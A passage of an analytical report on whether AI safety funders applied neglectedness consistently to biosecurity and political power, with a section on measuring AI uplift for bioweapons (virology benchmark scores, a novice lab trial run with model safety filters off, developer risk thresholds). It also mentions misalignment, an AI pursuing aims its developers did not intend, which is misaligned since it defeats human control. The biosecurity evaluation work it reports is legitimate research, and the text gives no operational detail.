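# Biosecurity, cybersecurity and political power: whether AI safety judged neglectedness by one standard

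## How neglectedness is measured, and why the choice of what to count matters

Neglectedness measures how few people and how little money already go to a problem. People who want their careers or donations to do as much good as possible treat it as a sign of how much one more person or dollar would add. The idea comes from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to try to find the most effective ways to help others, and it has had a large influence on AI safety, the field that tries to prevent advanced AI from causing catastrophes. The phrase "AI safety funders and researchers" covers a loose group: the grantmaker Coefficient Giving (until 2025 Open Philanthropy), the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, research groups such as Forethought in Oxford, and the researchers around them. They read one another's work and share many assumptions, but they make their decisions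 separately.

The charge is that AI safety funders and researchers judged neglectedness inconsistently. They took up AI-enabled bioweapons and cyberattacks even though biosecurity and cybersecurity were already large fields, with government agencies, university departments and, for cybersecurity, a whole industry. They gave far less attention to the concentration of political power, and one reason offered was that political scientists and other institutions already deal with it. It is hard to see why a crowded field, meaning one where much work is already under way, should have kept them out of politics but not biosecurity. The charge assumes that neglectedness was the reason for the decision, which should be checked against what people wrote. It also assumes that "crowded" meant the same thing in each case, which depends on how one counts the existing work.

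### Three factors that multiply

Holden Karnofsky developed the framework of importance, tractability and neglectedness around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, the project that became Open Philanthropy, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *ITN framework* (2022). Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, worked out a quantitative version in late 2014. 80,000 Hours, in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, uses that version and defines each factor as a ratio:

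- Importance = good done ÷ share of the problem solved
- Tractability = share of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- Neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar (or extra person)

When the three factors are multiplied, "share of the problem solved" and "percentage increase in resources" cancel, because each appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator. This leaves good done per extra dollar, which is what a donor wants to know. Splitting it up is useful because people can sometimes estimate the factors when they cannot estimate the whole.

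On this definition, neglectedness is a matter of proportion. An extra million dollars increases spending by 50% in a field that spends two million, but by only 0.01% in one that spends ten billion. Treating that proportion as important assumes diminishing returns, meaning that each further person or dollar achieves less than the one before because people tend to take the best opportunities first. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* gives the example of childhood vaccination in sub-Saharan Africa. Expanding it in the 2000s would have saved a life for about $300 in today's money. Donors and governments have since funded most of that work, and the cheapest life-saving programmes now cost around $3,000 per life.

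The usual assumption is that returns are logarithmic, so each doubling of effort solves the same additional share of the problem. Suppose one problem receives $1 billion a year and another $10 billion, and a doubling would solve a tenth of either. The doubling costs $1 billion in the smaller field and $10 billion in the larger, so a dollar achieves ten times as much in the smaller one. If progress is k × ln(R), where R is the resources already at work and k is tractability, then adding d increases progress by k × ln((R + d)/R). For small additions, this is close to k × d/R, so the gain is inversely proportional to the resources already at work.

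80,000 Hours calls the logarithmic curve the most plausible, but allows that returns might diminish faster or somewhat more slowly. The logarithmic curve is a modelling convention with some theory and evidence behind it. When fields differ in size by a factor of a hundred or more, the exact curve matters less to the comparison than the figure used for R.

### Two counts of one field

Suppose a field employs 10,000 people, and 20 of them work on the part of the problem that advanced AI creates or changes. A funder is considering paying for ten more people to join those 20.

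A whole-field count includes everyone in the established field, so ten newcomers raise the workforce from 10,000 to 10,010. With logarithmic returns, the gain is ln(10,010/10,000), or about 0.001. (One unit is whatever progress a field makes when its effort grows about 2.7-fold.) An AI-specific count includes only the people who work on the part of the field that advanced AI creates or changes. If the newcomers raise that number from 20 to 30, the gain is ln(30/20), or about 0.41. The AI-specific count therefore makes the same work by the same ten people look about 400 times as useful.

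Much of that factor is spurious, because 0.41 measures progress on a smaller problem. If the AI-specific part makes up 5% of the whole problem, progress of 0.41 on the part equals about 0.02 on the whole. That is still about 20 times the 0.001 from the whole-field count, because the AI-specific part is 5% of the problem but has only 0.2% of the workforce. If it were only about 0.25% of the problem, the two counts would agree and the funder would have no reason to prefer that part to the rest of the field.

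The case for entering a crowded field through its AI-specific part depends heavily on the 5% figure, which nobody can look up. A funder who thinks AI accounts for half of the danger gets 0.2 instead of 0.02, while one who thinks the AI angle is mostly hype gets a number close to zero. Two people can therefore agree on every headcount and still disagree about whether to enter. In that case they disagree about importance, even if they call it neglectedness.

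The scoring system that 80,000 Hours publishes shows how much the choice of count can affect a comparison. Every two points on its scale represent a factor of ten, so a field of 10,000 people scores 4 for neglectedness and one of 20 people would score about 9.4. The organisation has reasonable confidence that one problem is the better one to work on when its total score is at least 4 points higher, and it treats a lead of 3 or less as a close call. Switching from the whole-field count to the AI-specific count alone adds 5.4 points. Scaling importance down to 5% as well subtracts 2.6, and the remaining 2.8 points change a confident verdict to a close call.

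Forgetting that second step is a known mistake. In *ITN 201: pitfalls in ITN BOTECs*, Lizka (2025) describes back-of-the-envelope calculations (BOTECs) that use a broad definition of a problem to estimate its importance and a narrow one to count the effort already going into it. Her example is "improving institutional decision-making". Saner institutions would bring enormous benefits, and very few people work under that label, but a great many people who have never heard of it also make institutions saner. Multiplying the large benefit by the neglectedness of the label gives an inflated and meaningless result. 80,000 Hours also warns readers to assess scale and neglectedness as a pair, adding that a motivated person could make a problem look more or less pressing just by redefining it.

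80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* compares $1.6 trillion of total climate finance with spending of probably under $10 billion on reducing the chance of worst-case pandemics. The climate figure covers the whole field, while the pandemic figure covers only work on the most extreme risks. The same passage also compares philanthropic spending, which is $6–10 billion for climate and $1 billion for pandemic prevention. This reduces the gap from more than a hundredfold to between sixfold and tenfold. Pandemics may well be the more neglected problem on any count, but the size of the gap depends on which spending is included.

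### Carry-over

Using the AI-specific count means assuming that the other 9,980 people in the invented field do nothing for the AI-specific part of the problem, which is rarely true. Some share of an established field's work usually reduces the new part of the problem too, and this report calls that share the carry-over.

80,000 Hours calls this "indirect effort" and uses ageing as an example. Few research institutes try to prevent the causes of ageing directly, but many areas of biomedical research answer related questions or develop better methods, and most progress on ageing probably comes from that work. Counting only anti-ageing institutes would make it look as if almost no one were working on the problem.

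In the invented field, suppose that 1% of the other 9,980 people's work also helps with the AI-specific part. That is equivalent to about 100 extra people, so the newcomers join an effective workforce of 120 instead of 20, and the gain falls from 0.41 to about 0.08. If 10% of the others' work helps, the effective workforce is about 1,018 and the gain is about 0.01.

| Carry-over | Effective workforce before the ten join | Gain on the AI-specific part | Same gain, if that part is 5% of the whole problem |
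|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| 1% | about 120 | 0.08 | 0.004 |
| 10% | about 1,018 | 0.01 | 0.0005 |
| 100% | 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.00005 |

The whole-field count gave 0.001 for the whole problem. The AI-specific part scores higher than that at 1% carry-over and lower at 10%. The two figures are equal at just under 5%, because if 5% of the problem already gets about 5% of the field's effort, it is no more neglected than the rest of the field.

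An established field counts against entry only to the extent that its work carries over to the new part of the problem. Ten thousand people whose work barely touches that part leave it almost as open as it would be without them, while a few hundred whose work bears on it directly may have already taken the best opportunities. This applies equally to political science and virology. People who stay out of a field because others already work there, or enter a large one because its AI-specific part is empty, are making a claim about how much of the existing work carries over.

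Because carry-over is hard to measure, 80,000 Hours usually leaves indirect effort out of the neglectedness score and lowers the tractability score to compensate. It reasons that new direct work will make slower progress on a problem if others have already tried the promising approaches while working on something else. Another method is to weight everyone's effort by how well it targets the problem and use the weighted total for both neglectedness and tractability. Either method works if applied consistently, but counting only direct effort and then assuming ordinary tractability leaves carry-over out of the estimate entirely.

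### Neglected work inside well-funded problems

The framework does not require counting by problem. In *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems*, Linda Linsefors (2023) proposed counting the people and dollars behind a particular solution instead. She observed that governments and foundations spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on preventing nuclear war, but only a small fraction goes to preparing for its aftermath, such as research on foods that can grow without sunlight. A donor who ruled out nuclear war as well funded would miss that work. The AI-specific count applies the same idea by counting only a thinly staffed part of a heavily staffed field.

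Commenters on the essay disagreed with it, partly on the facts. Linsefors had offered rainforest protection as a neglected answer to climate change, and one commenter replied that almost nothing in climate philanthropy is as well funded as natural solutions of that kind. People outside a field are poorly placed to judge which parts of it are neglected. Another commenter, who works in biotechnology, was wary of any neglected solution to a popular problem, since the many people working on the problem may have had good reason to pass it over. He was applying to a company that makes biosensors from an unusual kind of molecule. It had almost no competitors if he counted only companies using that molecule, but a great many if he counted every company whose products did the same thing.

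A commenter also argued that the choice of problem accounts for most of the difference in how much good is done. Giving cash to the world's poorest people, the commenter said, does something like 100 times as much direct good as the same money spent on consumption in a rich country, and malaria nets do 1,000 times as much or more. On those figures, most of the advantage of nets, measured in factors of ten, comes from helping the global poor at all, and only the last factor of ten comes from picking the right intervention. That is a fair reason to start with broad problems but not to stop there, since the right intervention still does ten times as much good.

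One participant in the same thread described changing social and political systems as ["basically politics, which is not a neglected area"](#), but added that they expected it to contain plenty of neglected interventions.

### Objections to the rule of thumb

Effective altruists have criticised neglectedness as a criterion for about as long as they have used it; the Forum's *ITN framework* entry lists objections from 2016 onwards. Several are relevant to the choice between the two counts.

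A problem may be neglected because it is hopeless. 80,000 Hours accepts this and says that neglectedness is a good sign only when others have stayed away for bad reasons. One such reason is placing too little value on whoever would benefit, which the organisation thinks society does with future generations. Judging whether the reasons are good or bad requires knowledge of the field, which a headcount doesn't provide.

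The assumption of diminishing returns is weakest for very small fields. Saulius Šimčikas (2020), in *A cause can be too neglected*, described the difficulties of starting from nothing. There is no knowledge to build on, every employee of a new organisation is a beginner, and supporters have to be won for a problem they have never heard of. 80,000 Hours likewise allows that returns may increase while fewer than about 100 people work on an issue. The invented field had 20 people on its AI-specific part, so the figure of 0.41 comes from the range where the formula is least reliable. With nobody on that part, the formula gives an infinite gain, which is absurd. In 2022, Will MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder avoided the problem by replacing neglectedness with "leverage", which describes how the work already done affects the value of further work, whether it raises or lowers it.

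A yearly headcount can also miss most of the relevant effort. For a one-off task such as inventing a vaccine, all past research on the question counts. Future effort counts too, and Lizka notes that people forget to allow for it when a problem is gaining attention worldwide. She also describes an "insider's curse", in which people know the work of their own network and overlook the rest. This bias is serious for a small community judging large outside fields, because it makes an AI-specific count too low in any field the community does not know well, and so favours entering that field.

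Broad problems cause a different distortion, which she calls the "cause-stuffing pump". It relies on a rule of thumb that most problems lie within a hundredfold range of tractability. The rule's rationale is that a problem ten times less tractable than normal would need ten doublings of effort, a thousandfold increase, to make the progress that one doubling usually brings, and few solvable problems are that hard. Suppose someone redefines a project to vaccinate 100 people so that it includes 100,000 more in an active war zone, almost none of whom can be reached. Importance rises a thousandfold, while neglectedness hardly changes because hardly anyone works on the additions. If the estimator then marks tractability down by a factor of 100, the most that the rule allows, the project looks ten times better, although the extra money would go to the same 100 people. The risk is greatest when someone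 compares a sharply defined problem with a vague one. AI-enabled bioweapons are fairly easy to delimit, unlike AI-enabled power concentration, in which a small group of humans gains great and unchecked power by controlling advanced AI.

Some critics would drop the headcount altogether. Since "percentage increase in resources" cancels out of the product, anyone who can directly estimate what an extra grant would achieve doesn't need the count. Lizka recommends weighing a particular project's expected effects and costs where possible, which it often is. A funder choosing between two proposals learns more by reading them than by counting the staff of the surrounding fields. But a funder deciding which fields to invite proposals from may have only a rough count to go on. There is also a case for neglectedness that does not depend on the easiest opportunities having gone. Donny Feng notes on the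 Effective Altruism Forum that a donor who enters an obscure area may draw in others, whereas money added to a popular one is more likely to duplicate what others would have funded.

I think these objections leave neglectedness standing as a way to decide where to look first.

### What consistency requires

A funder or researcher treats fields consistently if they use the same count for every field, or change it only for a reason that would also change the count for any other field with the same feature. "Most of this field's work carries over to the AI-specific part" is such a reason, because one can ask whether it is true of biosecurity, cybersecurity and political science and compare the answers. "Other people already work on it" is true of all three, so it can't justify counting one of them differently. Lizka writes that "the point is consistency" and allows estimators to adjust any of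 the three factors as long as the boundaries match.

Applying the whole-field count to all three causes would have weighed against AI-enabled bioweapons and cyberattacks as well as political power. Applying the AI-specific count to all three would have opened them all to consideration, subject to carry-over. Using the AI-specific count for biosecurity and the whole-field count for politics without giving a reason would be selective, because it would apply a standard to causes one is inclined to reject and relax it for causes one favours.

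The charge that neglectedness was used selectively holds only if the same people, or people relying on the same published reasoning, counted one way for the field they entered and another way for the field they left alone. Unequal treatment alone does not prove this. A funder can count the same way throughout and still reject a field because the problem seems less important or because nobody can name a project worth funding. And if one organisation entered biosecurity while another dismissed politics, neither was necessarily inconsistent.

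## Engineered pandemics: how funders entered an established field

The funder now called Coefficient Giving first looked at biosecurity while it was still a project of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Its staff interviewed four people who knew the field and published a short report, *Biosecurity*, in January 2014. They found plenty of public money but described philanthropic involvement as "quite limited". The US government had spent about $5.6 billion on civilian biosecurity in 2012, although less than a tenth of that went to programmes devoted solely to biosecurity. Foundations had mostly left the field. The Sloan Foundation spent $44 million on it between 2000 and 2010 and then closed its programme, and Carnegie and MacArthur had also moved on. The only funder the staff knew of with a dedicated programme was the Skoll Global Threats Fund, which spent about $1.5 million in 2011.

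Five months later Berger (2014), in *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas*, put biosecurity first among the catastrophic risks that GiveWell might fund. He knew that the government was spending about $5 billion a year on it but did not treat this as a reason to stay away. He measured crowdedness mainly by how much philanthropists gave. He defended this distinction between philanthropic and government money by arguing that governments and foundations "have different incentives and constraints", and that a foundation might influence a much larger amount of government money.

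Berger was therefore counting spending on the whole subject, but from only one kind of funder. That is defensible if foundations pay for things that governments don't. Advocacy is the most likely example, since agencies rarely pay outsiders to criticise how they spend their budgets. The January report had already suggested that advocacy might bring the highest returns because government spending was so large. By this argument, the size of the established field was a reason to enter it, though it would have been a drawback if all funding were counted.

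He applied the same test to other risks. US philanthropists spent hundreds of millions of dollars a year on climate change and tens of millions on nuclear security, and he regarded both as more crowded. He knew of no other catastrophic risk that received more than single-digit millions.

In early 2015 Open Philanthropy made biosecurity its top priority among these risks and began looking for a full-time specialist. Ebola was then spreading in West Africa, and the staff found it hard to predict how the new attention would affect crowding in the field. They wrote that they would be surprised if other funders soon took most of the promising opportunities.

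In 2014 GiveWell's staff thought natural pandemics were probably the largest current threat and expected biotechnology to create greater risks later. So the decision to enter the field did not depend on treating engineered pandemics as a separate problem.

### How the problem narrowed

By 2017 the ranking had changed. Zabel (2017), who worked at Open Philanthropy, told an audience of effective altruists that deliberate attacks were probably the biggest risk, natural outbreaks were a low risk, and laboratory accidents were somewhere in between. She called this a best guess and expected many people to disagree.

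Her argument started from the long-term future, so she was concerned with events that could derail civilisation. She thought such an event would have to kill hundreds of millions of people or even billions. Natural pandemics rarely kill that many. Humans have survived every disease so far, and she knew of only one confirmed case of a pathogen driving a mammal species extinct. But someone who wants to cause destruction can design a pathogen to do it, and gene editing and cheaper DNA synthesis were making that easier.

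In her account, researchers in the established field mostly discussed much smaller risks, and events with more than a million deaths had been "kind of taboo up until very recently". She thought this was partly because funding was scarce and researchers wanted their work to look relevant, which was easier with small outbreaks because they happen more often than large ones. If she was right, a field could spend billions of dollars a year and still do almost no work on the worst cases.

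Whether natural or engineered pandemics look like the larger problem can depend on the size of the event considered. In a 2008 survey, the median respondent gave a natural pandemic a 60% chance of killing at least a million people before 2100, and an engineered one 30%. For human extinction, the median estimates were 0.05% for natural pandemics and 2% for engineered ones. The respondents had no training in calibrating such estimates, so the numbers deserve little weight, but they illustrate how the ranking can change with scale.

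In 2017, Monica Schoch-Spana and colleagues at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security gave the narrower problem its name, global catastrophic biological risk, and its standard definition. Their working definition covers events in which biological agents could cause a sudden and exceptionally widespread disaster "beyond the collective capability" of governments, international bodies and private companies to control. Natural outbreaks, deliberate releases and laboratory escapes can all qualify. The definition narrows the field by severity alone, and the emphasis on engineered pathogens came from estimates of which events could be that severe.

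80,000 Hours first wrote about catastrophic pandemics in 2014. Its co-founder Benjamin Todd recalls the reasoning in *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*: major pandemics arise every few decades, and not much was being done to prepare for the next. 80,000 Hours' *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks*, which Gregory Lewis of the Future of Humanity Institute wrote in March 2020, covered a narrower category. His rough threshold was the death of 10% of the world's population, or about 780 million people at the time. This excluded antibiotic resistance, for which the worst case that anyone had modelled was 100 million deaths over 35 years, and COVID-19, which the World Health Organization had just declared a pandemic.

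Lewis called the remaining problem "somewhat neglected". Biosecurity spending ran to billions of dollars a year, which he cut to about $1 billion after a "guesstimated" adjustment for how well the money served to reduce catastrophic risk. Most of that $1 billion came from work with other aims. The US government alone planned to spend about $3 billion in 2019, so his estimate implies that at most a third of the field's money was helping with the worst cases. The $1 billion was still at least ten times the spending on AI safety, which he put at tens of millions.

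### What the early grants added

Open Philanthropy's first grants went to organisations already in the field or close to it. In April 2015 it recommended $300,000 for the Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense, co-chaired by Tom Ridge, the first US Secretary of Homeland Security. The panel brought together policymakers, academics and security experts to assess American biodefence, then lobbied for changes. On the grant page, Open Philanthropy acknowledged the "large amounts of government funding (relative to many other potentially catastrophic risks)". The panel objected to how the government used that money, because biodefence had no central leader, no comprehensive national strategy and no single budget. In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave another $1.3 million so that the panel could keep pressing its recommendations. This was the kind of work Berger had in mind, using a small amount of private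 money to influence how a large amount of public money was spent.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security received far more. In January 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $16 million over three years, its largest biosecurity grant to date. Part of the money was general support for the centre, which Open Philanthropy regarded as the leading American think tank on biosecurity. The rest paid for a new initiative on catastrophic risks from pandemic pathogens. Open Philanthropy renewed its support in 2019 with $20.2 million, which also covered a programme for people early in their biosecurity careers, and later added $10 million. The three grants total about $46 million, slightly more than the Sloan Foundation had spent on its entire programme.

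The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security organisation in Washington, got $6 million over three years to develop new work on catastrophic biological risks. NTI's *Global Catastrophic Biological Risks* lists exercises in which senior decision-makers rehearse their response to a biological catastrophe. NTI also worked with the Johns Hopkins centre on the Global Health Security Index, which rates the preparedness of 195 countries.

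Lewis later described three options for a newcomer: add money to the whole of conventional biosecurity ("buying the index"), steer existing work towards the worst cases, or build something separate. He favoured steering. That preference, like the grants, is in tension with the idea that catastrophic pandemics are a separate problem, because steering only works if the field's people and methods are also useful against the worst cases.

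### After COVID-19

COVID-19 ought to have made the problem less neglected. By Todd's figures, it probably killed more than 20 million people and cost the world over $10 trillion, and governments could no longer regard a pandemic as hypothetical. 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* estimates that US biodefence spending rose from $17 billion in 2019 to $27 billion in 2026, but still calls the resources "modest". If returns are logarithmic, that increase makes an extra dollar about 37% less valuable, which is a small change for a method that compares problems by factors of ten.

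Estimates of US spending depend more on what they include than on the year they cover. Lewis put 2019 spending at about $3 billion, counting only the budget lines for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, which made up 23% of a $14 billion health security budget. The newer profile includes more and gives $17 billion for the same year, over five times as much. By comparison, spending rose 1.6-fold over seven years that included a pandemic.

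Many people in the field had hoped for a larger response. In *Global catastrophic biological risks*, Christian Ruhl's guide for the donor advisers Founders Pledge, Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation said that policymakers had "pandemic fatigue" and were tired of spending money on pandemics. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins centre, described the same fatigue inside government. Todd is unsure whether the world is any better prepared than it was.

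Open Philanthropy's judgment hardly changed after the pandemic, which it said had "strengthened our resolve". It still saw "relatively little philanthropic support in this area". Its biosecurity fund, now under the Coefficient Giving name, has made more than 140 grants worth over $260 million, according to Longterm Wiki. The fund concentrates on risks from advanced biotechnology, including AI's role in them, and its projects include better respirators and new methods of detecting pathogens.

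By Berger's original test, though, biosecurity is far less neglected than it was. In 2014 he knew of no more than a few million dollars a year in philanthropic funding for biosecurity, whereas Todd now puts such funding for pandemic prevention at $1 billion. The two figures may not cover the same work, since GiveWell's staff mentioned the Gates Foundation in 2014 without putting a number on its contribution. But Berger had considered nuclear security crowded at tens of millions. Todd can still call pandemics neglected because he compares them with climate change, which gets at least six times as much from philanthropists.

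A funder who kept to the 2014 test would need another reason to stay, and the worst-case category provides one. 80,000 Hours cites an April 2024 estimate that the world spends around $130 billion on preventing and mitigating outbreaks, with work on the most catastrophic pandemics remaining especially neglected. It accepts that biosecurity is less neglected than AI safety, even though AI safety has grown quickly since 2023.

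### How much the established field left out

The evidence only partly supports Zabel's account of the field. Specialists were already paying attention to deliberate attacks. *The vital importance of a web of prevention* describes a traditional division of labour in which public health dealt with natural disease, laboratory safety with accidents, and biosecurity and disarmament with deliberate release. The US government stockpiled vaccine against an attack with smallpox, a contagious virus. Scientists also debated engineered pathogens, arguing publicly from 2011 about experiments that made H5N1 bird flu transmissible between ferrets. The US National Institutes of Health, which had initially funded the work, later declared a moratorium on such experiments. When GiveWell was learning about the field in 2013, Michael Osterholm, a longtime public health researcher, was among those who told its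 staff that a research accident could conceivably cause a pandemic.

The field's attention did lean towards natural outbreaks and familiar agents. Emerging diseases fell outside the traditional idea of bioterrorism, but by 2015 they had become "a major target of the biodefense community", according to *Reassessing Biological Threats*. *Protecting the Nation from Health Security Threats* (Inglesby and Cicero, 2017) began with the shocks since 2001, including the anthrax letters, SARS, Ebola and Zika. That list is weak evidence that engineered pandemics were neglected, since none has happened that it could include, but it does show what people in the field had been working on.

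There is better evidence that few people were planning for the worst. PreventionWeb's *Risk communication strategies for the very worst of cases* summarises a Johns Hopkins study of 2017–18, which found that catastrophic biological risk was an emerging concern among "a discrete set of scientists and organizations", mostly in Europe and the United States. The GHS Index's *Bigger than COVID-19* said that decision-makers were still not planning for novel or engineered agents. Both findings come from recipients of Open Philanthropy's money, who had an interest in the conclusion.

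The staffing and budget of the Biological Weapons Convention are evidence of neglect that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. The convention is the main treaty against state biological weapons programmes, and the Soviet Union broke it with a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. When Lewis wrote, about three people worked on the treaty full time, its budget was smaller than a typical McDonald's, and the 2018 meeting had ended a day early for lack of money. Diplomats and arms control specialists had known about the danger for decades but had left the treaty with almost no staff or money.

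How much of the field's other work carries over depends on the work:

- **Surveillance.** Doctors and health agencies mostly notice an outbreak when people fall ill, which works for natural and engineered diseases alike if symptoms appear quickly. It fails if a pathogen spreads silently, as HIV can for a decade. Metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample of waste water or nasal swabs, could catch such a pathogen without anyone knowing what to look for. Governments have begun to pay for this. The 2026 US budget includes money for a detection system, and Britain is piloting one.
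- **Vaccines and treatments.** An anthrax vaccine does nothing against a contagious virus, and the US government has spent billions of dollars on countermeasures of that narrow kind. Broad-spectrum vaccines and faster manufacturing would help in almost any pandemic. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, doubts that they would be enough, because someone designing a pathogen may be able to work around them. He expects the best defences to come from physics and engineering.
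- **Diagnostics.** Tests for known diseases will miss a new one. The ability to devise and distribute new tests quickly carries over almost completely.

In 2017, Zabel said it was "somewhat of an open question" how far work on small outbreaks helped with large ones. She guessed that persuading governments to take biosecurity seriously would help equally with both. 80,000 Hours now says more definitely that many of the best preparations for milder, more likely outbreaks also reduce the worst risks. If so, counting only people who work explicitly on catastrophic pandemics would make the problem look far more neglected than it is.

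### Was the category drawn to look neglected?

Any field can look neglected if it is defined as only the part that few people study. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum raised a similar objection to *How well funded is biosecurity philanthropy*, which had remarked on how little philanthropy went to policy advocacy, biosecurity technology and catastrophic biological risks. The commenter agreed about advocacy but not about the other two, because vaccine research and stronger health systems in poorer countries also reduce catastrophic risk. The author admitted to sloppy wording but held to the main point.

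The boundary is loose. In *On Defining Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*, Palmer, Tiu and colleagues noted that some scholars regard epidemics as the only global catastrophes in the historical record, while others say epidemics don't qualify at all. In *Guarding Against Catastrophic Biological Risks* (2023), Yassif, Korol and Kane reserved the term for events that could severely damage civilisation and might threaten its long-term survival, and called COVID-19 a warning shot. Yet COVID-19 arguably meets the Johns Hopkins definition, given how badly governments failed to control it, though it falls far short of Lewis's 10%. The independence of the Johns Hopkins definition is also open to question, because the centre published it some six months after Open Philanthropy's $16 million grant.

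The best reply is that these funders based the threshold on what they value. In 2014, when Berger still counted all of biosecurity, including its government funding, he was already looking for risks that could change humanity's long-term trajectory. He also gave a reason to expect the most extreme risks to be neglected. Future generations would gain most from preventing such a catastrophe, but they cannot hold today's governments to account. Lewis did not try to make his estimate as small as possible either. He left carry-over in it and reached a lukewarm verdict.

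That reply works only for people who share the values behind it. If up to a third of the field's effort already helps with catastrophic pandemics, they must make up more than that share of the problem to be more neglected than the rest of biosecurity. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, forecasters and specialists gave median estimates of roughly 1–3% for the chance that a biological catastrophe kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2100. With eight billion people alive, that is an expected toll of at least 8 to 24 million, about the same as COVID-19's. The true figure could be much higher, since such an event might kill far more than a tenth. Even so, someone who counts only the deaths of people alive this century could reasonably doubt that catastrophic pandemics make up more than a third of the danger from disease, whereas they make up nearly all of it for someone who also counts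 the generations that extinction would prevent.

Lewis conceded this when he wrote that a lower threshold would push priorities back towards conventional ones. Some critics reject the premise. The philosopher David Thorstad has argued that the case for extreme risks from engineered pandemics is weak. The tournament's specialists also already worked on catastrophic risks, so their estimates may be too high.

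A severity threshold can also apply outside biology. In political science, an extreme case is a dictatorship that nobody could ever remove. A funder who leaves out ordinary outbreaks when counting work on pandemics has no obvious reason to include ordinary election monitoring when counting work on permanent dictatorship.

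## AI-enabled bioweapons: what AI safety researchers added to biosecurity

The worry about AI and biological weapons is uplift, the extra ability a person gains from an AI model compared with other available tools, such as a search engine. By late 2026, AI developers, government institutes in Britain and the United States, and several nonprofits were testing models for uplift.

In December 2023, OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework, a policy that lists the dangerous capabilities it tracks and what it will do as models acquire them. OpenAI later pointed out that this was well before any model came close to current capabilities. The framework deals with "new risks of severe harm", and in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for one of its models, OpenAI explains that it tests biology ahead of chemistry because biological threats could be more severe. Its argument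 was based on the severity of the harm and what its own product might do. The number of people already working in biosecurity played no part, which is unsurprising because a company has reason to test its own product however many others work on the same risk.

Governments seem to have reasoned similarly. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies and governments have both named AI-driven biological risk as one of the most important emerging risks to study.

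Researchers did consider neglectedness when choosing what to work on within the subject. Hong and colleagues justified their laboratory trial partly on the grounds that most public studies had tested planning on paper, and that the few hands-on ones had at most ten participants. In January 2026 Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours interviewed Richard Moulange, who works on AI and biosecurity at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British policy organisation. Moulange complained that researchers had concentrated on whether AI helps novices, and that defensive technology received too little investment. Neither argument depends on how many people work in biosecurity as a whole.

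Some AI safety researchers stayed away from biology because they doubted the problem was tractable, not because the field was crowded. According to Wiblin, they worry mainly about misalignment, where an AI system pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. They expect that an AI able to take over the world could also make pandemic viruses so easily that no preparation would help. Moulange disagrees with this argument.

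### What the newcomers measured

For years, the best reason not to worry much about chatbots and bioweapons was that making such weapons requires tacit knowledge, the practical skill that laboratory workers learn by doing. When an experiment fails, a textbook rarely explains why. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, produced the Virology Capabilities Test to find out whether AI models could help solve such practical problems.

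Each question describes an experiment in detail, often with a picture, and offers four to ten statements about it. A response earns credit only if it picks out every true statement and no false one. Virologists who had doctorates or were working towards them wrote and reviewed the questions, which leave out explicitly hazardous material. OpenAI uses 322 questions, while the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) puts the full benchmark at 279, of which 172 need images.

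SecureBio tested 36 virology experts on questions from their self-declared specialities, and they averaged 22.1%. Teams of experts reached about 40%, and the best model of early 2025 scored about 45%. In September 2026, OpenAI measured GPT-6 Astra at 55.78%, or 63.11% if every refusal counts as a correct answer. SecureBio, which excludes refused questions, got 57.8% for the same model. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives a score of about 61% for the model's successor.

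A model's high score on this test might mean little to someone doing laboratory work. The experts who averaged 22% do virology for a living, so a person can evidently succeed in the laboratory while failing most of the test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* makes a related point, describing the test as a measure of relevant knowledge and not of the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish.

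Hong and colleagues tested whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters off. The other 76 had the internet without AI. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received safety training, but nobody taught them laboratory technique or told them which materials to use.

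Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, against five (6.6%) in the internet group. A difference of one person is weak evidence about whether AI helps or hinders. But the AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, and more of its members completed 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers monitored, which hints that AI helped. When the researchers pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval is consistent with no effect, but it makes a very large effect unlikely for novices using the models of mid-2025. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource.

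The trial is the largest public one of its kind. Biosecurity specialists had long argued that tacit knowledge was a barrier, and the trial measured how far AI lowered it for beginners. One of the two senior authors, Luca Righetti, works at METR, an organisation that tests AI models. Most of the other authors work at Active Site, which ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

The evidence of uplift is stronger for people who already have training. According to Moulange, Anthropic found that PhD-level biologists gained little from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gained a meaningful amount from Claude Opus 4, and came close to the threshold the company had set in advance with Claude Opus 4.5. He expects AI to help moderately skilled people most, since beginners tend to fail even with good advice and the most capable groups can already manage without it.

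### Where the developers' thresholds stand

OpenAI and Anthropic each use two thresholds, a lower one for known weapons in the hands of people with little expertise and a higher one for new weapons.

| Developer | Lower threshold | Higher threshold | Judgment in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: the model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat | Critical: the model helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without people | GPT-6.2 Astra meets High (November) |
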